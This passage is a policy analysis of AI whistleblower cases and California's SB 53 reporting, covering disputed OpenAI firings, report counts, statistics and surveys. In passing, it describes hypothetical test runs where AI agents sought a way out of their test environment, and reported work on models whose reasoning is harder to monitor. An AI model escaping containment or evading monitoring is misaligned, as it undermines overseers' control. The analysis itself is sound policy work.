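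Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that the executive's coworkers will draw their own conclusions. Outsiders can't prove it, but the executive could get access to the company's records if she brought a claim. She isn't publicly known to have done so. Sayidali and colleagues also present her dismissal as part of a pattern, but one disputed case is weak evidence of a pattern, especially when the company gives a specific reason that would justify dismissal if true.

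### The three OpenAI safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

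The researchers believe OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They gave their account in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

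The public still doesn't know what Korbak, Wang and Balesni shared. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. There were also rumours about a leak to The Information, a news site, which had reported that OpenAI was working on models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny being the source and point out that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such models. They also mention rumours that they shared a board-level memo, and say the company never raised this with them.

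The company's evidence apparently includes messages on their personal phones. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the phones and found auto-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

Because the messages were deleted, OpenAI may be unable to show what the researchers sent, and the researchers may be unable to show that they sent nothing secret. If the case reached the point where OpenAI needed clear and convincing evidence, the missing messages would hurt the company more. But OpenAI might argue that discussing work in disappearing messages broke its rules, whatever the messages contained.

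**With whom they shared it.** Each researcher describes a different situation:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He says OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and he says the company gave him no details.
- Balesni was working with people outside OpenAI on a commitment among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning possible to monitor. He says he coordinated this with executives and board members and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. According to Koch and his co-authors, OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
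- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. In the letter, she doesn't mention sharing it with anyone.

Constantin reports that the three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. The denial would be surprising if it included authorised sharing, since Korbak's job was to help METR investigate. In their letter they say, more narrowly, that they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They also say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.

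Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects disclosures to METR or Redwood Research, which aren't public authorities. METR's staff were investigating with OpenAI's permission, but they weren't OpenAI employees, so a disclosure to them wasn't an internal report either.

Balesni's account of what the company told him is therefore awkward for OpenAI's reputation but may help its legal defence. If OpenAI fired him for talking too much to outside safety groups, it fired him for something California law doesn't protect. The dismissal may have been unfair, particularly if the company had encouraged the contacts, but unfairness alone doesn't make it retaliation.

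The researchers would have a better claim if they had also made protected reports inside the company. All three worked on safety, and at least Korbak and Balesni have a good argument that they were covered employees. If one of them had told a manager that a planned model would break OpenAI's safety framework, a court could ask whether that report contributed to the dismissal, and OpenAI would cite the outside contacts as an independent reason for it. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues describe open disagreement about safety but don't identify a report of this kind.

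OpenAI's treatment of other employees would be useful evidence. The three researchers write in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about pacing AI development, a term Wang coined. If the other signers kept their jobs, the company could argue that it doesn't fire people for being outspoken. The researchers could ask how many colleagues kept their jobs after exchanging disappearing messages with outside experts or opening an email by mistake.

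### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October 2026, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissals and OpenAI's security incidents. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to continue OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Constantin reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November.

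The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Clear answers would settle much of the factual dispute. But individual members of Congress can't force a company to answer a letter, and OpenAI could refuse to discuss personnel matters.

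The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers". This is reasonable in everyday English, but it doesn't affect whether California law protects them.

The letter also describes two other OpenAI employees, whose warnings would be easier to protect. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, these two had told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning these warnings.

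The two employees spoke to people inside the company who had the power to fix the problem. The law would protect them if they reported a breach of a promise in the safety framework, or if they were covered employees warning of a catastrophic risk. The later breach would make it harder for OpenAI to call their concerns unreasonable.

By early December, there was no publicly known reply to the October letter, and no publicly known lawsuit or agency finding about the three dismissals. This is only weak evidence that the researchers have taken no action, because agencies can handle complaints confidentially. The researchers generally have until autumn 2029 to sue under section 1102.5. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the dismissals, but Nolan says that inquiry is about cybersecurity incidents and risks.

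### How to code the cases

Someone who wants to count retaliation cases needs a rule for separating accusations from findings. A simple one assigns each worker to the latest stage that public evidence supports:

- **Alleged:** the worker or someone else says publicly that the company punished her for a warning, but she isn't known to have filed a claim.
- **Filed:** she has started a lawsuit or arbitration, or complained to an agency, and nobody has decided the claim.
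- **Settled:** the two sides have ended the dispute by agreement, without a finding.
- **Proved:** a court, arbitrator or agency has found retaliation after considering both sides' evidence.
- **Rejected:** a court, arbitrator or agency has decided against her.

A case still counts as "filed" after a court temporarily orders the company to reinstate the worker, because the court hasn't yet decided whether the company retaliated. Rejected cases need a note of why they were rejected. For example, a court that rejects a claim because the worker sent her warning to a non-profit may never consider why the company fired her.

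| Worker | Worker's or supporters' claim | Company's answer | Law available | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, April 2024 | OpenAI fired him because he gave the board a security memo | He leaked information; his concerns didn't lead to his departure | Section 1102.5, if he reported a violation; SB 53 not in force | Alleged |
| Devin Kim, xAI, September 2025 | xAI fired him for repeated safety complaints | No immediate comment | Section 1102.5, if he reported violations; SB 53 not in force | Filed; no outcome confirmed |
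| Executive, OpenAI, January 2026 | Advocates link her dismissal to her objections to "adult mode" | She discriminated against a male employee | Section 1102.5, if she reported a violation; SB 53 probably doesn't cover the subject | Alleged, by advocates |
| Tomek Korbak, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | OpenAI punished him for safety work, including talking to METR | He mishandled sensitive information | None for disclosures to METR; section 1102.5 or SB 53 for qualifying internal reports | Alleged |
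| Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | OpenAI fired him for putting safety before its short-term interests | He mishandled sensitive information | None for disclosures to outside groups; section 1102.5 or SB 53 for qualifying internal reports | Alleged |
| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | OpenAI used a pretext; she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it | She mishandled sensitive information | None for opening the email; section 1102.5 or SB 53 for qualifying internal reports | Alleged |

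Of the six cases in the table, five are alleged, one has been filed, and none is known to have been settled or proved. No court is known to have ruled on any of these dismissals, so it would be wrong to conclude either that all six people were fired for speaking up or that the companies have been cleared.

### Why many cases stay hidden

**Mixed motives** can keep a worker from bringing a case. A worker who has missed deadlines and also reported a danger may believe her manager when he blames the deadlines. Even if she suspects retaliation, a lawyer who gets paid only for winning may turn her down because the company can plausibly point to the deadlines. California's burden of proof is meant for cases like this, but it helps only workers who bring a claim.

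Private settlements hide both strong and weak cases from the public. Suppose a dismissed engineer has lost $300,000 in unvested shares and thinks she has a 40% chance of recovering them in court. Her claim is worth about $120,000 before legal fees. The company might offer $150,000 to avoid a public trial and the disclosure of its internal messages. It would be sensible for her to accept. An outsider who learned about the payment couldn't tell whether the company had retaliated or just wanted to save money.

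Many disputes end before anyone files a claim, because the worker signs a release in exchange for severance pay. OpenAI's old exit papers contained such a release. California restricts secrecy in some settlements over harassment and discrimination, but companies can usually keep settlements over AI safety warnings confidential.

Arbitration hides cases that do go ahead, because the hearing and the decision are usually private. A worker could prove retaliation without her former colleagues finding out. Sayidali and colleagues accuse companies of using arbitration clauses to keep disputes out of view. Employers usually defend arbitration as faster and cheaper than a trial, which can be true for workers too.

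California requires private arbitration providers to publish basic data on their employment cases, including the employer's name, the worker's pay range and who won. A researcher could search these records for OpenAI or xAI. But the records list the subject only as "employment", so the researcher couldn't tell a claim about an unpaid bonus from one about a warning that a model could help someone start an epidemic.

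## What counts of reports can show

Court and arbitration records leave out everyone who warned about a danger and kept their job. From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to produce a yearly report on the warnings that covered employees have sent in, which will give a figure that includes some of these people.

Nobody outside that office knows whether the first total will be zero, 5 or 50. This is a good time to work out what each would mean, because once the number is out, people on both sides will probably think it confirms what they already believed.

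### California's first official count

The count that SB 53 requires is narrow. California's attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor anonymised totals for reports that covered employees made under the law's whistleblower chapter and that the office has reviewed since its previous report. The law uses the words "produce" and "transmit", not "publish". It sets no exact due date and doesn't list the figures to include, so a single sentence with one number might comply.

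Many warnings won't be in that number:

- reports from employees who aren't covered, such as the billing engineer who reports a broken promise under section 1102.5;
- reports to a manager, to the company's anonymous channel or to a federal authority;
- warnings from contractors and from testers at outside firms;
- reports that the attorney general has received but not reviewed.

Tech Policy Press found it unclear whether SB 53 means California's attorney general or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, since a state can't order a federal official to write yearly reports. The law would still protect a covered employee who reported to the US attorney general, because that is a federal authority, but her report would not be counted in the total.

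Covered employees can use the attorney general's hotline, but if an anonymous caller won't describe her job, the office can't easily tell whether her report belongs in the count. SB 53 also doesn't specify whether referring a call to another authority counts as reviewing it.

Outsiders won't be able to check the total because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. The exemption also covers companies' incident reports and their assessments of risks from using models internally. It doesn't mention the yearly summary, so a journalist could probably request the summary if the attorney general didn't publish it. But the summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security.

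Confidentiality alone could justify removing most of the detail. If the summary mentioned one warning about agents escaping from a test environment, Ruth's manager would have six people to suspect. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means the public can't check the number the attorney general reports.

The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a similar summary of critical safety incidents, starting on the same date. If that office reviewed a dozen serious incidents and the attorney general reviewed no employee reports, somebody should ask why no insider warned the state beforehand. The explanation could be innocent, because staff have little reason to report an incident that their company has already reported.

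By early December 2026, no count of employee reports under SB 53 was publicly known, and the EU's AI Office hadn't published one for its own tool. The visible activity in California was enforcement. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced in August, and wider monitoring of whether AI companies obey California law.

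California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The department's case summary in *Read the California DOJ Weekly Newsletter* (2026) describes the breach as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. According to the summary, the claims are based on public nuisance and unfair competition law. It doesn't mention a warning from an employee.

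An employee may still have made a report, because the office would have good reason not to disclose it. The lawsuit therefore can't be counted as a whistleblower success or as evidence that nobody used SB 53.

### Whether the state can assess a warning

People are less likely to report to an office they don't expect to understand them, so the state's expertise affects how many reports it gets. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that AI expertise in California's government "barely exists". They cite a survey of frontier AI company staff in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

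Koch's own organisation, AIWI, ran that survey, and unanimous answers are more likely when respondents are few or already worried. The survey also predates the OpenAI lawsuit, which may have changed some minds. But even a share far below 100% would still be a bad sign for a reporting channel.

Ganz and Koch also report that the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. One person could sort a handful of reports by urgency, but is unlikely to know enough about pathogens, network security and model behaviour to judge all of them.

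In a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and her colleagues write that California will need stronger ways to evaluate AI systems and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also list how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape the system for years. They mainly discuss companies' disclosures, but checking an employee's warning would take the same specialists and tests.

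Those specialists are in demand. Since working on the Carnegie report, Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has joined OpenAI.

Even a good specialist needs evidence. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. SB 53 makes developers keep unredacted copies of their published safety documents for five years, but it has no such rule for test logs. If an official asked for Ruth's logs in March, the company might already have deleted them in a routine cleanup.

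A warning about a danger that breaks no law could be counted as "reviewed" in the yearly total and still lead to nothing, because perhaps no agency can act on it. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announces recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing during training and deployment, wider incident reporting and the authority to order an emergency shutdown. The shutdown power would matter most for whistleblowers. The Legislature hasn't passed these proposals.

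Two laws Newsom has already signed may help sooner. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems' safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The attorney general could use these laws to find someone to read Ruth's logs, though the auditors who know these systems best may have the same developers as clients.

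### Tips and complaints at federal agencies

The SEC runs the best-known American whistleblower programme. According to figures that Beri and Baker cite, it received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one award for every 530 tips.

The other 529 tips may still have been useful. Cases take years, so many of the 47 awards will have been for older tips. The SEC also pays only if a tip leads to penalties above $1 million, and one person can send in dozens of tips. The ratio mostly shows that a well-known channel that offers money attracts many unusable tips. Beri and Baker still credit the programme with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

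Critics say that only 30 to 50 employees sort these tips. At 2024 volumes, that would be 500 to 830 tips per employee a year, or two or three every working day. An AI office would receive far fewer tips but might need weeks for each one, because a model's behaviour in testing takes longer to check than a false invoice.

SB 53 is likely to produce far fewer reports than the SEC receives. The SEC hears from staff, investors and customers across the whole economy. About 62% of its whistleblowers are insiders, and the rest come from outside the company they report. Outsiders can notice fraud in published accounts but can't see an unreleased model, and California's total excludes them in any case. If the law covers 1,000 people across all developers, even ten reports in a year would be one for every hundred people covered.

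The US Labor Department counts retaliation complaints, not the warnings workers raise. S.1792 would send AI workers' retaliation complaints to the department, so its figures would become the main official record of how AI companies treat people who speak up.

Those figures would need to include the grounds for dismissal, though, because dismissed claims would otherwise look like false accusations. Many of the department's early Sarbanes-Oxley cases failed because the worker's employer was a subsidiary of a listed company, and disputes over who is a "covered employee" could defeat claims under SB 53 in the same way.

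The number of retaliation complaints is also hard to interpret. It can be low because employees are too frightened to give warnings, which leaves their employers with nobody to punish. A good new law could raise the number for several years, as more people speak up and more of those punished for it know where to complain.

### Why the same count can mean opposite things

Suppose each person with a concern sends at most one report. The expected number of reports is then:

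Reports = N × q × p

N is the number of staff, q is the share of them with a reportable concern, and p is the chance that someone with such a concern reports it. Two companies with 3,000 employees each could look like this:

| | Few concerns, high trust | Many concerns, low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (N) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Share with a reportable concern (q) | 1% | 10% |
| People with a concern | 30 | 300 |
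| Chance that each one reports (p) | 50% | 5% |
| Expected reports | 15 | 15 |
| People who stay silent | 15 | 285 |

A regulator who knows only the count of 15 can't distinguish these companies, although one of them has ten times as many worried employees and 19 times as many silent ones. The regulator can infer only that q × p is about 0.5%. Estimating q and p separately requires other evidence, such as anonymous surveys.

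Changes in the count over time are ambiguous in the same way. If the company with many concerns received 30 reports the following year, its dangers might have doubled, or its staff might have become twice as willing to speak. If it fixed half its problems and made its employees twice as willing to speak, q would fall to 5%, p would rise to 10%, and it would still receive 15 reports, so the count would show neither improvement.

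The number of covered employees, N, is uncertain too. California's total includes only reports from covered employees, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to tell the state how many they have. A developer with 3,000 staff might count 150 of them as covered or 1,000, depending on how its lawyers read the definition. Three reports would be 2% of the smaller group and 0.3% of the larger one. A company that reads the definition narrowly will also tend to have fewer reports in the total.

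The number of reports can also differ from the number of problems. Six people saw the runs that worried Ruth. All six might write to the attorney general, producing six reports about one problem, or each might assume that one of the others had written, producing none.

Counts this small can also change a lot by chance. If the attorney general reviewed 4 reports in the first year and 8 in the second, a newspaper could truthfully write that AI warnings had doubled. But even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, 12 reports would split at least that unevenly between the two years about 39% of the time.

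### What zero reports would mean

The first total could easily be zero. The expected number of reports, λ, is N × q × p from the formula above. If people decide independently and each is fairly unlikely to report, the probability of receiving no reports is close to e^(−λ).

| Expected reports (λ) | Chance of receiving none |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 15 | about 1 in 3 million |

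So a year without reports rules out only values of λ above about 3, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would be strong evidence that a company is unlike either one in the previous table, where λ was 15, but much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong there. At a company with 3,000 employees, λ = 3 could mean that 3 people have concerns and are certain to report them, or that 60 people have concerns and each has a 5% chance of reporting.

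A count of zero is even less informative for a smaller group. If only 200 employees are covered, λ = 3 could mean that 30 of them (15%) have a serious concern and each has a 10% chance of reporting it.

Counting for more years narrows the range of possible rates, but slowly. Two years without a report would rule out a steady rate above about 1.5 reports a year, and three years would rule out a rate above 1.

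The calculation also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because employees don't decide independently whether to report. They talk to each other and watch what happens to colleagues. If there is a 25% chance that the whole workforce distrusts the attorney general's office and will send it nothing, the probability of zero reports is at least 25%, however many dangers employees know about.

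Another reporting system provides a real example of a zero count. In 2024, xAI filed no reports with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material, while other AI companies filed 67,000 AI-related reports, according to AIWI. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI annotation workers said that its chatbot Grok had produced such material at users' request. Their accounts don't prove that xAI had something to report in 2024, but few people would now take its lack of reports as a sign that there was nothing to find.

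### Cases that became public

Without official figures, people who want to know what happens to AI whistleblowers use collections of known cases. AIWI has published one with 22 cases. The insider's name is public in 6 of them, and insiders spoke anonymously to journalists in the other 16.

The named cases concern Daniel Kokotajlo and the other Right to Warn signers, Frances Haugen of Facebook, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru of Google, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla, and Shane Jones of Microsoft. AIWI finds that people tried internal channels first and that every case led to some change at the company. The consequences for the whistleblowers varied widely. Three founded organisations, and one still works for the company he criticised. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but he can't find work.

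AIWI chose the 22 cases from more than 70 it reviewed. It used public sources and asked the individuals for comment, but didn't contact the companies. The finding that every named case led to change is less encouraging than it sounds, because a warning that changes something is more likely to become well known. The list would not include an engineer who gave up after her manager ignored her email.

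The collection also mixes industries and subjects. Poulson objected to a censored search engine that Google was building for China, and Krupski reported safety problems at a carmaker. Their experiences are relevant to anyone thinking of speaking up, but they don't show how a frontier AI developer treats a tester who reports a dangerous model.

AIWI concludes from its anonymous cases that anonymous reporting is now far more common than public disclosure. That could be true, but the comparison is weak because the named cases unfolded over years, while AIWI picked the anonymous ones from a single 12-month period. Media interest in AI also grew, so journalists were looking harder for sources.

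OpenAI accounts for 6 of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for 5. These counts don't show that the two companies are the most dangerous, because they may have more staff, more staff with concerns, or staff who are more willing to talk. Reporters also follow OpenAI more closely than they follow most of its competitors. A single case can also involve many people, and one of xAI's five rests on the accounts of more than 30.

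The 16 cases show that some insiders had concerns serious enough to take a risk over. They took those concerns to the press, and American law mostly doesn't protect disclosures to the press. They may have done so partly because press coverage gets results. In August 2025, the press published an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. Afterwards, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. A confidential report to one attorney general might have led only to a referral.

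Beri and Baker designed their collection more carefully and drew from a much wider pool of cases. They took a random sample of 30 cases from public lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes filling in up to 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. When the evidence about someone's motives was unclear, they left that field empty.

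Beri and Baker acknowledge that random sampling doesn't remove the lists' bias towards famous cases. The lists also leave out failed warnings and people who kept quiet, so the sample can't show why some people speak up and others don't. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who knew but didn't report, but that information was too sparse to publish.

The share of whistleblowers who are anonymous depends heavily on which cases are counted. Of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers, 4 (13%) are known to have sought anonymity, while 16 of the 22 cases in AIWI's collection (73%) are anonymous. Neither figure is an estimate of how many AI employees would want to hide their names. Beri and Baker think that anonymous people are less likely to become famous and that distress may keep some whistleblowers from planning ahead, whereas AIWI set out to find anonymous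 cases. Even if the 30 had been a fair sample of all whistleblowers, 4 out of 30 would be compatible with a true share from about 4% to 31%.

All four whistleblowers who wanted anonymity got it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform and protect its systems against intruders.

Most of the 30 made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. That is soon enough to be useful when a fraud lasts three years, as was typical in the sample. A year would be too long for Ruth, who has until next month.

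### Paying people to report

Beri and Baker's first recommendation is to pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty that results from their reports, as the SEC does. SB 53 doesn't offer rewards, and in California they raise problems that don't arise in finance.

Their own cases offer only modest support. Money seems to have been a motive in 8 of the 30 (27%), and moral motives appeared in at least 26. The only person who might have acted for money alone was Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. But these counts understate what rewards could do, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

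Beri and Baker rely more on other research, including a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. They also cite economic models in which the best reward rises with what the wrongdoer gains and what the whistleblower stands to lose. Because both are large in AI, Beri and Baker suggest paying a higher percentage than the SEC's 10–30% unless the penalties are very large. The reward must stay below the full penalty, or an employee and her company could agree to break the law, collect the reward and split the profit.

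One objection to paying for reports is that money attracts false ones. Beri and Baker answer that false reports do little harm as long as they rarely succeed, since companies then still have a reason to obey the law. They are right about the companies' incentives, but false reports also take time to read. An office with one AI expert could spend most of the year on guesses sent in the hope of a reward, and miss Ruth's email.

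Another worry is that payment could weaken people's moral reasons for speaking up. The experiments that Beri and Baker cite conflict on this point.

The bigger difficulty in California is that the penalties are small. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation of its transparency rules at $1 million, so a 10–30% share would be $100,000 to $300,000, roughly what a median Anthropic engineer earns in equity in a year. If California also copied the SEC's rule that penalties must exceed $1 million for a reward, no single violation would qualify.

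An employee who warned of a danger that broke no law would earn nothing, because there would be no penalty to share. Employees would therefore have a financial reason to report a late filing but not a model that could help someone start an epidemic. The state could pay a fixed sum for useful warnings of danger, but an official would have to decide which were useful, often without knowing what would have happened without the warning.

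Rewards would also make the yearly totals harder to compare. If California introduced rewards in 2028 and reports tripled, much of the increase would probably come from a higher p.

Beri and Baker's proposal for an advice service is cheaper and may suit AI better. Whistleblowers are often under severe stress. In a study of 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies, half had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Violations of AI rules can also be hard to recognise. An adviser could tell Ruth whether she probably has reasonable cause and which promise in the framework to cite. The service could also publish how many people asked for advice and then decided not to report, which no agency's count of reports can include.

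### What to publish with the number

SB 53 leaves the attorney general free to publish much more than a total, within the limits on confidential information. Here is what a useful summary of 2026 might contain, with invented figures:

| Figure | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, people and separate concerns | 9 reports from 7 people about 5 concerns | Colleagues may report the same runs |
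| Covered employees | About 900 at all developers | Nine is a lot from 900 people and very few from 9,000 |
| Recipient | 3 sent straight to the attorney general, 6 after an internal report | A high share of direct reports may mean that staff distrust internal channels |
| Subject | 6 broken rules, 3 dangers that broke no law | Nobody else in California could have made the 3 with SB 53's protection |
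| Time to reply | Median 12 days, longest 70 | A slow office discourages the next person |
| Action taken | 2 investigations, 3 referrals, 4 closed | "Reviewed" can mean that someone read it and filed it |
| Retaliation claims | 1 filed, no decision yet | A report that costs someone her job will deter others |

Some of these figures would take extra work to collect. The attorney general would have to ask developers how many covered employees they have. Retaliation claims go to the courts or the state's Labor Commissioner. An employee may also lose her job a year after reporting, so the office would need to update the figures for earlier years.

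A median reply time also doesn't show whether the office replied in time in the cases that matter most. Twelve days is quick for a warning about a misleading statement in a transparency report, but too late for one about a release ten days away. The office could also publish how many urgent warnings it answered before the event the employee was worried about.

With nine reports, a detailed table might identify someone. Statistical agencies have for decades reduced this risk by merging small categories, replacing low numbers with "fewer than five", or adding several years together. California could publish the subjects of reports for all developers combined and give no figures for single companies until there are enough reports to make identifying anyone unlikely.

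The reasons for closing reports would be especially useful to legislators. Suppose the attorney general closed four reports in 2026. If an expert found that the employees had misread their logs, the system worked as it should. If the danger was real but unlikely to kill more than 50 people, the Legislature would learn that SB 53's threshold excludes good reports, and could lower the threshold.

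## Estimating the warnings never given

Besides Ruth, five people saw the runs in which agents looked for a way out of their test environment. If none of the five has reported the runs, the attorney general's total can't include them. Whether their silence is a problem would depend on their reasons.

One employee asked the head of security, who showed her a fix, and she was satisfied. Another isn't sure he read the logs correctly. A third likes her team and doesn't want to embarrass it. A fourth considered posting the logs online but didn't, because they would reveal how the model works. The fifth is on a work visa, has most of her savings in unvested shares, and is afraid.

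Silence is a chilling effect when a person would have made a lawful report without the consequence she feared. Only the fifth silence meets this test. The first four people would have stayed quiet anyway, out of satisfaction, honest doubt, loyalty and proper confidentiality.

"Lawful" warnings here include those the law doesn't protect. The billing engineer breaks no law by warning the attorney general that a model could help someone start an epidemic, even though SB 53 probably doesn't protect him. If he keeps quiet because he could lose his job, that is also a chilling effect.

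The test has two weaknesses. First, it can miss people who have more than one reason not to report. Suppose the fifth colleague is afraid and also believes that nobody at the attorney general's office could read her logs. She fails the test because she still wouldn't write if she lost her fear, but she wouldn't write to a more competent office either, because she would still be afraid. A survey therefore has to ask about the two reasons together as well as separately. Second, people can mistake their fear for doubt, since deciding that the logs are ambiguous is more comfortable than admitting to being scared.

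### Asking staff

The most direct method is to ask employees whether they saw misconduct and whether they reported it. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey® U.S. Trends Report* (2025) gives results from more than 2,800 US employees. In 2023, 46% had observed misconduct, and 64% of those had reported it. In the reports formula, q was 46% and p was 64%, so about 17% of all employees had seen misconduct and not reported it (0.46 × 0.36).

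The reporting rate had been 75% in 2017 and 71% in 2020. Perceived retaliation also fell after 2020, to 49%. If people kept quiet mainly because they saw colleagues punished, less retaliation should have led to more reports. The people most likely to suffer retaliation may have stopped reporting, which would lower both figures.

Estimates of q vary a lot between surveys. The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024) describes a survey of over 12,000 employees in 16 countries, in which 25% had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity in the past year. The wording of a single question could easily make a survey of AI staff wrong by a factor of two.

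Ethisphere's *2025 Ethics & Compliance Report*, which draws on more than 1.2 million employee responses at 98 companies, found that half of those who witnessed misconduct didn't report it. Common reasons were fear of retaliation, concern about harming relationships, and doubt that a report would change anything. According to *EEOC v. Morgan Stanley*, a web page by the employment law firm Outten & Golden, 59% of the respondents who would not report misconduct cited fear of retaliation. None of these figures isolates the effect of fear.

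Multiplying these figures gives 30 of every 100 witnesses. That would be a ceiling on the number kept quiet by fear if the people the 59% describes, who said they *would* not report, were like the witnesses who did not, but they may not be. It would be a ceiling because many probably had other reasons too, and some would have stayed quiet without the fear.

People in powerful positions also seem to stay silent about misconduct. EY, the accounting firm, found that 43% of board members had chosen not to report a concern about misconduct in the past two years, compared with 19% of employees. Directors probably see more misconduct, and some may be protecting colleagues or themselves. Fear may also be a reason, since four in ten directors said they had faced retaliation for reporting or had seen someone else suffer for it.

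A survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, may provide evidence about AI companies. It is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. A five-minute core survey and a ten-minute extension cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and where people take them. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for. AIWI has promised a report, but no results were publicly known by early December 2026.

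Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* summarises an earlier AIWI survey, in which most insiders at frontier companies didn't know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half weren't confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. The second finding matters more here because a ban on retaliation won't remove honest doubt, though an adviser who could look at the logs might. The first finding may be out of date for covered employees in California, who should have received notice of their rights since January 2026.

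*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study estimating that 82% of AI workers stay quiet because they fear damage to their reputations. Their silence can count as chilling because they fear a consequence, but it is mostly one the law can't prevent, since no statute stops colleagues from thinking that someone is a nuisance. The figure also can't be read as an estimate of 1 − p, because a person who says nothing in a meeting may write to her manager afterwards.

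### When the law changes

Surveys depend on people describing their own motives. Economists can instead wait for a law to remove one of the feared consequences and see whether people start speaking up.

In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work (New Jersey's law covers discrimination, harassment and retaliation). Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied about 3.65 million Glassdoor reviews of employers from 2015 to 2021 in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022). They couldn't see which reviewers had signed an NDA, but they knew how common NDAs were in each industry.

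Their main method compares three differences at once. In an invented example, average ratings in California fall after the law by 0.30 stars in industries where nearly everyone has signed an NDA, and by 0.10 in industries where few have. The extra fall is 0.20. But high-NDA industries might be getting worse everywhere, so they repeat the calculation for states that didn't change their laws. There the falls are 0.06 and 0.02, an extra 0.04. Subtracting 0.04 from 0.20 leaves 0.16 stars that neither a national trend in those industries nor a general change in California can explain.

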